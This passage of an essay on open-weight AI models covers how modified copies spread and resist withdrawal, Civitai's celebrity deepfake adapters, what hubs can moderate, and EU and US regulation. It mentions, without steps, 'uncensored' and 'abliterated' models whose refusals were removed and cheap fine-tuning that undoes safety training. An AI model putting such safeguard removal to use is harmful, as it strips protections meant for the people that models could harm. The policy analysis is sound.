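Hosted services have weaknesses too, as the cheap attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service showed. A fair comparison would therefore assume that an attacker can use some of a closed model's abilities, but not all of them without limit. Wallace and colleagues cautiously assumed fuller access in their biology tests, where they used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most an attacker could get from it.

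Small additions can also build up. If each new open model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but ten releases add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the total risk.

### Licences and irreversible harm

A licence works best against breaches that people can fix afterwards, such as a missing credit or an unpaid fee. A sexual deepfake made with a modified image model or a fraud can do lasting damage to its victims, but the authorities can still act against the offender and try to prevent the next case.

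If a million people download a model and 99.9% of them obey its licence, 1,000 people still don't. That would be a very good result for a rule about credits. But if the model could help a single person start a pandemic, one of those 1,000 would be enough. Ending that person's licence afterwards would not undo the harm, and no court could award enough damages to cover it.

Large organisations may be among those who break the rules. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

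Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes the best case for waiting anyway. Alexander expects smaller disasters to come first, because AI should make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and because most bioterrorists have been incompetent. An expensive wave of hacking, or a couple of deaths in an AI-assisted anthrax attack, would frighten governments into acting long before anything worse happened. In the meantime, people would keep the benefits of models that no company can take away from them.

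Alexander admits that this could go wrong, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban after the first attack would also stop only later releases. The model used in that attack would already be on many people's computers, where somebody could keep improving it.

Licence terms are therefore a reasonable tool for harms that people can repair or at least contain, which include nearly everything game companies worry about, but a poor one when a single breach could kill a great many people. For a model that could do that, the developer's real safeguard is deciding, before publishing the weights, what the model should know and whether to release it.

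## How do modified models spread, and can they be withdrawn?

Modified versions of a popular open-weight model can appear within days of its release. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, spread unusually fast. It received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, a record for the site, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), Ifeng's (凤凰网) Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

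### Following one release

Qwen3.8-27B has about 28 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight, the file takes up

28 billion × 2 bytes = 56 GB.

Before the release, Alibaba could have tested the model further, changed it or kept it private, and Hugging Face could have refused to host it. Once people began downloading the file, neither company could control the downloaded copies. On 28 October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 7.52 million downloads, a figure that normally covers only the past month.

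Other people then make the file smaller. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up about 14 GB, which a good home computer can handle. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists a model of similar size that someone compressed to 3.9 GB so that it runs on a laptop. Developers sometimes compress their own models. Tencent published compressed copies of its Hy3 model within eleven days of releasing it.

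People upload fine-tuned and merged versions as well as compressed ones, and some uploads combine several changes. One version of Qwen3.8-27B had 1.73 million downloads in October, nearly a quarter as many as the original. Its name includes "Fusion", "Uncensored" and "GGUF", a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Its maker seems to have removed the model's refusals and compressed the result, and may also have merged it with other models.

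Alibaba could ask Hugging Face to remove this version, and Hugging Face could delete it. But anyone who already had a copy could upload it to another hub, put it on their own website or share it through BitTorrent, which sends files directly between users' computers. Each new host would have to decide separately whether to remove it, and BitTorrent has no central host that could do so.

| Where the model is | What the developer can do | What the hub can do |
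|---|---|---|
| With the developer, before release | Test it, change it or withhold it | Nothing |
| On the developer's own page | Require registration or delete it | Restrict or delete it |
| On another user's page, as a modified version | Ask the hub to remove it | Restrict, label or delete it |
| On a different hub or website | Ask that site to remove it | Nothing |
| On a private computer | Nothing | Nothing |

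The developer's own page may not be the main source of its model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 had 117,000 downloads on 28 October, while a compressed copy from an outside research group had 1.38 million. By that date, eleven days after DeepSeek last updated its files, another user had also uploaded an "abliterated" version, named after a technique that finds and cancels the pattern inside a model that produces refusals. If DeepSeek had deleted its page that day, it would hardly have affected most people looking for the model on Hugging Face.

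A mod spreads in much the same way, but only among people who have the game it modifies, and an update to that game can break the mod. Alibaba can't break a modified Qwen model by releasing a new version of Qwen, and people can keep using the old version. Old models remain popular. AI World reported that people downloaded Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both released in 2024, more than 500 million times in one later year.

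### How many models and downloads are there?

Hugging Face published its autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), on 30 November. According to Ifeng's summary, the site has more than 3 million public models. Users created about 2 million new repositories (pages that store a model, a dataset or a small web app) in the first ten months of 2026. More than 170,000 models derive from Qwen.

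The company's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed models and versions prepared for fine-tuning. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, Alibaba would need a large staff just to look at each new derivative of its models. The true number of derivatives is probably higher, because many uploaders don't say which model they started from.

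Most of these models have few users. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reported from the summer edition that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. Just 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. With 2.96 million models on the site at the time, that was

0.015 × 2,960,000 = 44,400 repositories.

A hub could therefore review nearly everything people download by checking about 44,000 pages instead of 3 million. That is still a lot of work, but it makes the site's size a weaker excuse for not moderating it.

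Download figures are less useful for judging danger. Among models whose size was known, those with under 1 billion parameters accounted for 83% of downloads, and those with over 100 billion accounted for only 1%. The most capable open models are among the largest, and a single copy could be enough for a serious attack. Download figures also don't measure the number of users. AI World points out that they include people who download a model repeatedly, sometimes to make it look popular. Automated programs may also download the same file every time they start.

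The counts also leave out copies that people share outside Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (2026), an independent study of open models, draws mainly on Hugging Face's public data too, so it has much the same gap.

### Deepfake models on Civitai

Civitai is the model hub most like a mod site. It specialises in image generators, and many of its users share adapters, the kind of modified model most like a mod. An adapter might add a drawing style, a type of clothing or a character, and its page shows sample pictures, tags and comments. An adapter made for one base model often won't work with that model's successor, but users can keep using the older model.

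Many of these adapters generate pictures of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how many there were and who they depicted. The researchers collected the records of every Civitai model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". They then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for versions of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, leaving out the least used. Finally, they read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 models and labelled each one by hand. They didn't generate any images because they thought using the models would be unethical.

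The first search found 34,439 "Celebrity" models with 14.9 million downloads in total, an average of about 430 each. The earliest dated from November 2022, when Civitai opened, and users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Four-fifths of the models were LoRA adapters. According to online guides, someone could make an adapter in about 15 minutes with 20 photographs and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

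Hawkins and colleagues labelled about 2,080 models in the second group as deepfake models, and 96% of these depicted women. Many of the women were actors or musicians, but the "Celebrity" tag also covered people with only a small following online, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The study found no sign in any model's description that the person depicted had consented.

Many of the models appeared to be for making sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", though only 0.2% "nude". The low figure for nudity may partly reflect uploaders' discretion, since Civitai banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people. But it didn't clearly ban models that could produce such pictures, so an uploader could follow the rules by choosing modest samples.

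These figures probably understate the problem, since people can also make deepfake models at home or share them in private groups. But the researchers relied on uploaders' tags, which are sometimes wrong, and didn't check what the models could produce. Someone who downloaded a model may also never have used it, or may have used it to make thousands of pictures.

Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, the month the study appeared, under pressure from the payment companies it relied on. It had left the loophole open for two and a half years, so it seems to have acted more to protect its income than out of its stated belief that people have a right to their own likeness.

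After the ban, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, the news site 404 Media reported in July 2025. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban may have made most of the models harder to find. But nobody outside those communities knows how many other models people kept on their own computers. The re-uploads also broke Hugging Face's rules, which already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents.

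### What hubs can do

Hubs have four main ways to control what people download: gated downloads, content rules, takedowns and labels.

On Hugging Face, the publisher of a gated model can require users to log in, share their contact details and accept the licence before they download it. The publisher can approve everyone automatically or review each request. Each person is checked only once, whereas an API key is checked every time it is used.

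Meta tried a strict gate in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, somebody had leaked them through BitTorrent. A gate fails completely if one approved person shares the file, and the risk grows quickly with the number of people approved. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n people is

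1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 100 people, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. A gate can therefore protect a model shared with a few laboratories, but it's almost useless for keeping a popular model secret. It may still be worth having for a popular model, because it shows users the terms and gives the developer evidence that they accepted them.

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, suggest that developers might eventually give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users for approved purposes. This would be closer to hosted access than to what people now mean by an open-weight release. It could suit a specialised biology model with a few hundred serious users, provided they had to store the weights securely.

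The effect of a content rule depends on how a hub words and enforces it. Hugging Face had a stricter rule on consent than Civitai, and Hawkins and colleagues found 197 deepfake models on Hugging Face, compared with 1,884 on Civitai. This gap doesn't prove that the rule worked, because Civitai attracts people who make images, while Hugging Face hosts every kind of model. The 197 also remained online despite the rule, which suggests that Hugging Face mostly waited for complaints. People were downloading them about 78,000 times a month. At that rate, they would match the lifetime downloads of Civitai's 1,884 in about 19 months.

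Takedowns work better when a hub looks for forbidden models itself. Civitai prohibited photorealistic depictions of children, and the study found no models designed to make them. The site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing another 5 to 10 a month. People who make this material usually share it in more private places, so the study could easily have missed some models. Even so, the contrast with the tens of thousands of celebrity models suggests that Civitai could have removed many more of those if it had wanted to.

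Civitai could have started by banning the most active uploaders. Only 2,804 accounts had posted "Celebrity" models, and one account had posted 975 of them. Banning such accounts would probably have reduced the supply more than deleting the most popular models, because downloads were spread widely. The 100 most popular models had about 1.4 million downloads, less than 10% of the total. The uploaders could have opened new accounts, but they would have lost their followers and any tips they earned. Tips were a weak incentive, since all the "Celebrity" models together had earned only about $1,500.

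Labels are the least restrictive measure. A hub can mark a model as unsuitable for some audiences or show which model it came from, which helps companies avoid problems when choosing a model. However, uploaders write most of the labels, so the information is reliable only if they are honest. Labels can also help people misuse models. The "Celebrity" tag that Hawkins and colleagues used to count deepfake models also made those models easy for everyone else to find.

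Hubs also have a growing number of uploads to review, and some come from AI agents. Ifeng reports that agents created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026. A hub that relies on users to report bad models will struggle if programs can upload them faster than people can report them.

### Who bears the burden?

The main objection to these measures is that they inconvenience honest users while people with bad intentions get the same file elsewhere. A student may have to wait for approval, and an automated program may stop working because it can't get past a gate. A publisher can also refuse people for commercial or political reasons.

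The objection is strongest for "uncensored" language models. Petropoulos and colleagues say that Hugging Face hosts thousands of them, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Some users want help with crimes, but others write violent fiction, study computer viruses or are tired of a model that refuses harmless questions. Safety researchers need such models too. Deleting them all from Hugging Face would hurt the legitimate users, and a determined criminal could still remove a model's refusals at home.

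The concern about burdening legitimate users is much weaker for deepfake models. Hawkins and colleagues propose that hubs require uploaders to prove that the person depicted has consented. An actor who wanted to share a model of his own face would have to send a form, which is a small burden compared with what a woman suffers when strangers can make sexual pictures of her. A consent rule would also affect few other users, since most models don't depict a particular person.

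### Reducing access is different from recalling copies

A hub can make a model harder to get, but people who argue about hubs often confuse this with being able to take the model back. Many people who would download a deepfake model from the first page of search results won't join a private group to ask for one, and some don't know how to train their own. Programs that fetch a model from Hugging Face whenever they start will also fail if the model is removed, at least until somebody changes the address.

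A model can stay in wide use even after the company that published it removes it. Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 and deleted its page from Hugging Face in August 2024. Other users put copies back on the same site. When Hawkins and colleagues checked a few months later, people were still downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

Software companies have the same problem withdrawing code they have released. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news digest, reported around the end of November 2026 that the security company ThreatBook had removed its hacking tool CyberStrikeAI from GitHub because attackers were using it. Users had already made more than 1,300 forks, and independent forks stayed online. ThreatBook now plans to sell the tool to verified businesses, which would give it some control over new customers but none over people who have the old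 version.

Recall is even less useful for adapters, because they are easy to replace. Even if Civitai erased every copy of a deepfake adapter, someone with 20 photographs could make another in 15 minutes. The hub would do better to keep refusing new uploads and keep the old ones out of its search results than to try to delete copies it can't reach.

Fast removal matters more for large models, because few people could rebuild them. If a hub removes a dangerous model within an hour of its release, perhaps only a few hundred people will have a complete copy, and some of them may agree to delete it. After eleven days, as with DeepSeek's model, outsiders may have published compressed and uncensored versions that are more popular than the original. The hub can still remove those versions, and should if the danger is serious, but it can no longer assume that an attacker doesn't have the model.

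## Does deciding what becomes official give the developer control?

A developer that can't recall a modified model can still refuse to include the changes in its official model. This power defines tinkering, and it is the only one of the five controls that open-weight developers keep in full. Its value depends on how much the people who modify models want the developer's approval.

### What selection is worth to a modder

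A modder whose work becomes official can gain money, a job and a much larger audience, as the makers of Counter-Strike did. Tang and Makadok note that companies can also offer prizes and certifications. But a company may want only the modder's idea, and it can copy the most successful features into its own add-ons.

A company's rejection of a mod matters most when the mod needs the company's servers or store. A new costume for an online game is of little use if the company's servers never show it to other players. Tang and Makadok add that some producers keep enough technical control to disable a product that a customer has modified.

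A modified AI model still runs if the original developer rejects it. For example, ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Turbo LoRA v1.0* (August 2026) described an adapter that lets MiniMax's H3 video model work in eight steps or fewer. The group LightX2V shares the adapter from its own Hugging Face page, and users load it alongside the original model. MiniMax's approval might bring the adapter more users, but it wouldn't make the adapter work better.

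Most modified models are obscure, but rarely because a developer rejected them, since their makers usually don't submit them to anyone for approval. A modified model can also become popular without the developer's approval, as the "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B did.

### How users taught models to read longer texts

Developers have taken many ideas from users. The clearest example concerns the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. In early 2023 most open models could handle only a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

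Many of these models, including Llama, encode word order by rotating pairs of numbers. Each pair has its own speed θ, and the model rotates it by an angle of m × θ for the token at position m. When a text is longer than any used in training, the slowest pairs reach angles that did not occur in training, and the model's output deteriorates.

A developer known as kaiokendev proposed dividing every position by a fixed number, and researchers at Meta published the same idea at about the same time. Dividing by 4 gives the 8,000th token the position of the 2,000th, which the model can handle. But it also slows the fastest pairs, which help the model tell neighbouring words apart.

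Another user, bloc97, found a way to slow some pairs more than others. The speed of a pair is

θ = b⁻ᵏ,

where b is normally 10,000 and k runs from 0 for the fastest pair to almost 1 for the slowest. Raising b to 1,000,000 slows each pair by a factor of 100ᵏ. The fastest pair doesn't change, a pair in the middle becomes 10 times slower, and the slowest becomes nearly 100 times slower.

Meta made the same change in Code Llama, its 2023 model for programmers, but called it "adjusted base frequency". A third user, emozilla, posted a version on Reddit that adapts to the length of each text, and Alibaba used it in Qwen 7B. This history comes from *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023). Peng is bloc97 and Quesnelle is emozilla, so they had an interest in claiming the credit, and Meta may have reached its version independently. Alibaba's use of the Reddit method is harder to explain as independent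 invention.

Peng and colleagues combined these ideas into a method called YaRN. It extended Llama 2's context window to 128,000 tokens, and fine-tuning took less than about 0.1% as much data as the original training. Laboratories still use it. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) notes that Olmo 3, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has YaRN built in with a scale factor of 8. That matches the increase in the model's context window, since

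8,192 tokens × 8 = 65,536 tokens.

Ai2 used the formula but not anyone else's weights. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), it trained the smaller model on another 50 billion tokens and the larger one on another 100 billion to make the longer context window work.

### Tools, discoveries and people

Volunteers also built popular tools for compressing models, including the software behind the GGUF file format. Hugging Face's summer report, as summarised by Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), suggests that such tools have changed what laboratories release. Laboratories no longer need to start with a small model and work up to larger ones, because other people can quickly compress a large model to run on local machines.

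Outsiders' discoveries can be useful too. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study based on interviews with people from 14 open language-model projects, gives an example from Ai2. Two outside researchers, Land and Bartolo, had found that certain tokens make models fail in ways that are hard to predict but easy to repeat. An Ai2 interviewee said their finding led to work that improved Ai2's models, though he didn't consider it a direct contribution.

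Developers can also hire the people who have the ideas. The same study reports that people who had worked on BigScience's BLOOM took code and techniques to companies such as Mistral and Cohere. An interviewee from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said its open releases help it recruit people who might otherwise go to industry. This is similar to Valve hiring modders, except that the AI developer gains the person's skills but usually doesn't take over their old model.

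### Two attempts to accept outside work

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat came closest to running a language model like a modding scheme. Their InstructLab project, launched in 2024, invited the public to improve IBM's Granite models. According to AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, the project was meant to address the fact that people can't contribute to a language model directly, so their improvements appear as forks, which are expensive for the original developer to maintain.

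InstructLab therefore asked contributors for text instead of weights. A contributor who found a gap in the model's abilities wrote some sample questions and answers and submitted them on GitHub. If reviewers approved them, the project's software generated many more examples in the same style, and IBM trained a new version of the model on the result. IBM describes this as a repeating cycle. Contributors needed little technical knowledge, and Red Hat (2024) suggested subjects ranging from professional law to facts about Beyoncé. Someone whose submission was rejected could still use the same tools to train a version on a laptop, so even here rejection only kept their submission out of the official model.

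The scheme didn't last. On 2 September 2025, InstructLab announced that it would split up its software and become mainly a toolkit for people tuning their own models. It has since archived the repository that received contributions. In the announcement, InstructLab mentioned easier maintenance and didn't criticise the submissions. Copying a repository is normally the first step in proposing a change, and GitHub users had copied this one about 1,300 times, so a lack of interest probably wasn't the main problem.

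The other attempt did bring a modified model into a developer's official range. In 2025 Black Forest Labs, the company behind the Flux image generators, announced *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, which it had developed with the start-up Krea to avoid the glossy look of many AI pictures. The Decoder reported that the model was based on an existing Flux model and that Black Forest Labs sold the commercial licences. Krea's work also appeared on the developer's own page.

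This was a partnership between two companies, so it is weak evidence of what happens to a stranger's upload. It also required testing, and Black Forest Labs says both companies evaluated the model's risks before release. Once the weights were public, other people modified them without going through any selection. QuantStack's *FLUX.1-Krea-dev-GGUF*, an outsider's compressed copy, had 19,908 downloads in one month. Official status also did not tie Krea to Black Forest Labs permanently. Krea later trained its own image model from scratch and published it under its own name.

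### Why weights are harder to accept than ideas

A laboratory can read a formula like YaRN's, try it on a small model and use it when training the next large one. Modified weights are specific to one model, and nobody can read them as they would a formula, so the laboratory has to test the whole model again.

The side effects can be large. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public text, then trained separate copies on mathematics, computer code and educational writing. They also merged all four models by averaging their weights. Higher scores are better, and the last row shows their own method.

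| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 57.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Further trained on mathematics | 51.1 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Further trained on code | 30.0 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| Average of all four models | 54.7 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 59.9 | 50.7 | 17.3 |

Training on code made the model much better at coding but lowered its general-knowledge score by nearly half. Averaging recovered most of the general knowledge but lost most of the improvement in mathematics. The models were small and the tests used only 100 questions per subtask, but the differences are too big to be mostly chance.

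Testing each modification separately isn't enough, because they can affect one another. A laboratory choosing among ten of them would have

2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

possible combinations to consider. Game studios have this problem too, but they can often limit it by designing a game in separate modules. Tang and Makadok explain that modular design makes the effects of a change easier to predict, so people can work on one part without understanding the whole product.

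### Models built from separate parts

With FlexOlmo, Shi and colleagues tried to give a language model some of this modularity, so that hospitals, publishers and other organisations could contribute to it without handing over their private data.

The design is a mixture of experts, a model with several alternative blocks, called experts, at each layer. A small component called the router decides which experts handle each token. If the router gives expert i a share pᵢ, the layer's output for an input x is

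y = Σ pᵢMᵢ(x),

where Mᵢ(x) is that expert's output and the sum covers only the experts the router has chosen.

Developers normally train all the experts together. In FlexOlmo, each contributor trains a copy of the public model's expert on their own data, alongside the original. The original expert and the parts that all experts share stay fixed. Because every new expert learns to work with the same public one, the experts can work with one another. Without this training alongside the public expert, the average score in one comparison fell from 46.7 to 38.8. Each contributor also supplies a list of numbers that helps the router send suitable text to their expert, so adding or removing an expert doesn't require retraining.

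With seven outside experts, the model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier merging method. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. A developer using this design could therefore accept a medical expert, refuse one trained on extremist forums, and later remove the medical one if its data was faulty.

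That would make selection much more practical, but it still wouldn't give the developer control over released copies. Anyone with the weights could add an expert the developer had refused, or remove one the developer had added for safety. Contributors would also have to start again whenever the developer replaced the public model. Approving each expert separately wouldn't prove that the combined model was safe. Shi and colleagues found that several experts together sometimes improved results on tests where no single one had helped. Two experts that seem harmless separately might likewise be more dangerous together.

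### Names, certificates and early access

A developer can reward somebody's work without putting it into its own model. The easiest reward to give is a recognised name. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* counts Meta's rule that modified models keep the Llama name as one way a company can control those models. But every modified model must carry the name, including one with its refusals removed, so the name doesn't show which models Meta approves of. Meta would need a separate mark for approved models, and trademark law would help it stop other people from using that mark.

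Certification could supply such a mark. A developer might test a modified medical model, record a digital fingerprint of the exact file and list it in an official collection. A clinic could then check that it had downloaded the same file. Any later change would void the certificate, though the changed model would still run. Testing is slow and a popular model has a great many derivatives, so the developer could certify only some of them.

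Grants matter most to people who can't afford the computing they need. The interview study found that cloud companies give researchers computing credits, often on condition that they publish their results. A model developer could similarly require grant holders to keep a model's safeguards and name its source. Such conditions would have little influence on somebody making a cheap adapter at home.

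Early access is probably the strongest of these rewards, because a developer can offer it again with each new model. Hugging Face let some start-ups test unfinished versions of its SmolLM model and used their feedback before the final release. AI Singapore gives partners early access to its SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages. If a partner broke the rules, the developer could withhold early access to the next model, though the partner could keep the current one.

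### Who would follow the rules to be chosen?

Recognition matters to many people who build on open models. An interviewee from the Chinese company Ant Group said firms contribute to open projects partly in the hope that the project "will mention their company name on the next release". A start-up that wants customers or a researcher who wants a job might well accept safety tests and naming rules in return for a developer's support.

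The interview study found that most makers of modified models have no direct contact with the original developer. A Meta interviewee estimated that people had fine-tuned and re-uploaded about 60,000 versions of Llama. If Meta had worked closely with the makers of 600 of these versions, it would have covered only 1% of the total.

The right 600 could still matter a great deal, because a small share of models accounts for nearly all downloads. By supporting the most popular builders, a developer could influence which versions most businesses use and what people associate with its name. It would have much less influence on builders who want nothing from it, including hobbyists who prefer to work alone. Somebody who removes a model's refusals to help with fraud wouldn't apply for a certificate, because they have good reason to avoid the developer's attention.

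## Can regulators and cloud providers supply the missing control?

People who want nothing from a developer and never accepted its licence still have to obey the law. A government can regulate a model without owning copyright in it or having a contract with its users. It can put duties on the original developer, people who modify the model, businesses that sell products built with it, or the companies whose computers run it.

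### Who answers for a modified model in the EU?

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) on its "provider", the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The provider has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

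The Act doesn't settle whether somebody who fine-tunes a model also becomes a provider. The European Commission, the EU's executive, tried to answer this in guidelines published in July 2025. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

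Few fine-tunes come close. OpenAI spent 2.1 million chip-hours training the larger gpt-oss model, so the threshold for modifying it is about

2,100,000 ÷ 3 = 700,000 chip-hours.

Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 undoing the safety training of a Llama 2 model. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy about 100 chip-hours, or 0.014% of the threshold, so somebody could repeat the job 7,000 times before reaching the threshold. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications count together toward it, and advises companies to keep a running total.

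Cursor's Composer 2 is a rare example of a modified model above the threshold. Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing behind the model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. That training therefore used about three times as much computing as the base, or nine times the threshold, so Cursor would probably count as a provider in the EU.

A provider that modifies someone else's model has duties only for the modification. If the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model does too, and the modifier must also meet the stricter duties.

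Below the threshold, the guidelines don't specify who must keep the model's documents up to date. Orrick thinks the original provider implicitly keeps that job, even though somebody else made the change. There is an exception for a business that markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. A company that hides its base model behind its own brand could therefore take on the developer's duties.

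The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, and most never contact it. Orrick recommends that providers use their licences to make customers report changes, allow audits, accept limits on fine-tuning and pay any fines they cause. Much of the problem therefore still has to be handled through the licence, despite its weaknesses.

Open-weight developers can't easily follow this advice either. To qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, they must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The Commission accepts narrow safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. It would probably accept a ban on weapons development but not a duty to report every fine-tune.

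### A test based on danger as well as computing

Compute is easy to measure but is a poor measure of danger, since removing a model's refusals takes less compute than most other changes. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining the compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured check for risks that a modification creates or makes worse. Under their test, someone who spent $200 on fine-tuning could count as a provider if the change made the model much more dangerous.

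They also want someone to keep a copy of the original model, so that investigators can give both versions the same prompt. If only the modified version gives a harmful answer, the modifier is probably at fault. Keeping a copy is easy with an open-weight model, because the original stays available. But the comparison can understate the developer's responsibility. A model with its refusals removed may give a harmful answer that the original withheld, using knowledge that the developer put in the original and knew people could unlock.

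Hacker and Holweg apply the same reasoning to compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A business that substantially modifies a product can become its "manufacturer" under the directive, and Hacker and Holweg argue that this should happen whenever a modifier becomes a provider under the AI Act. An injured person could then sue the modifier without having a contract with it. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so hobbyists who share a modified model would often avoid this liability.

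### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made original developers responsible for much more of what others did with their models. It covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to assess the risks, add reasonable safeguards and undergo outside audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

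These duties extended to derivatives, including fine-tuned copies, so before release a developer would have had to consider how others might modify its model. A modified version would have become the modifier's responsibility only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That much computation would take about 21 million hours on an H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed, ten times the chip-hours OpenAI used to train the larger gpt-oss model. The original developer would therefore have remained partly responsible for almost every modified version.

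Opponents, including Meta, argued that this would discourage companies from releasing weights, because no developer can foresee everything that strangers will do. Supporters could answer that the bill required only reasonable care. A year later, OpenAI attacked its own gpt-oss model, showing that a developer can at least test for the most obvious dangers. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but this applied only to copies they controlled.

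Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

### The American bills of 2026

Congress has not passed a law on the most capable models, but several bills would affect open weights. The July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives publishing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had sold access to a model through an API would therefore have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time it released the weights, so it would have to prepare the report while it could still decide not to release them.

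The draft is less clear about those who modify someone else's model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a model that another company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the original training counts towards the total, even a tiny adapter could make the start-up a frontier developer. Otherwise, nearly everyone who modifies a model falls outside the definition. Either way, the heavier duties would not apply to small modifiers, because they start at $1 billion of AI development spending over three years.

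The draft would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), such an order could restrict how a frontier developer builds, deploys or uses the model, with penalties of up to $10 million a day. The order would work well against a hosted model. With an open model, it could stop the developer from distributing more copies but would not affect a hobbyist who already had a copy.

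The AI Kill Switch Act, another July proposal, has the same limitation. It would require leading companies to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Nobody has a reliable way to build such controls into a model file that users can edit.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals Congress had by early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

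Approval before release could be as effective for an open model as for a closed one, because nobody outside the company has a copy yet. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, would be harder to apply. If somebody had fine-tuned the model after its release, a court might have to decide whether the original developer was still responsible. SB 1047 and the Commission answered that question very differently.

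The Trump administration already approves some models before release under an unpublished framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this a de facto licensing system and points out that it's unclear which models it covers. An open-weight developer therefore can't look up whether it needs permission.

### Rules about products and acts

Some laws apply to what people sell or do, whichever model they use. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude pictures. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July. The amendment's other main changes also concern finished products rather than the modifier test. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties fall on whoever supplies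 the system, so a company that builds one from a modified Llama can't leave them to Meta.

A product ban avoids most of the legal problems with licences. Someone who sells a nudification app in France can't defend himself by showing that nobody owns copyright in the weights, that he never clicked "I agree", or that the copy he downloaded came without a licence. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and the authorities don't have to prove that the model's developer lost money.

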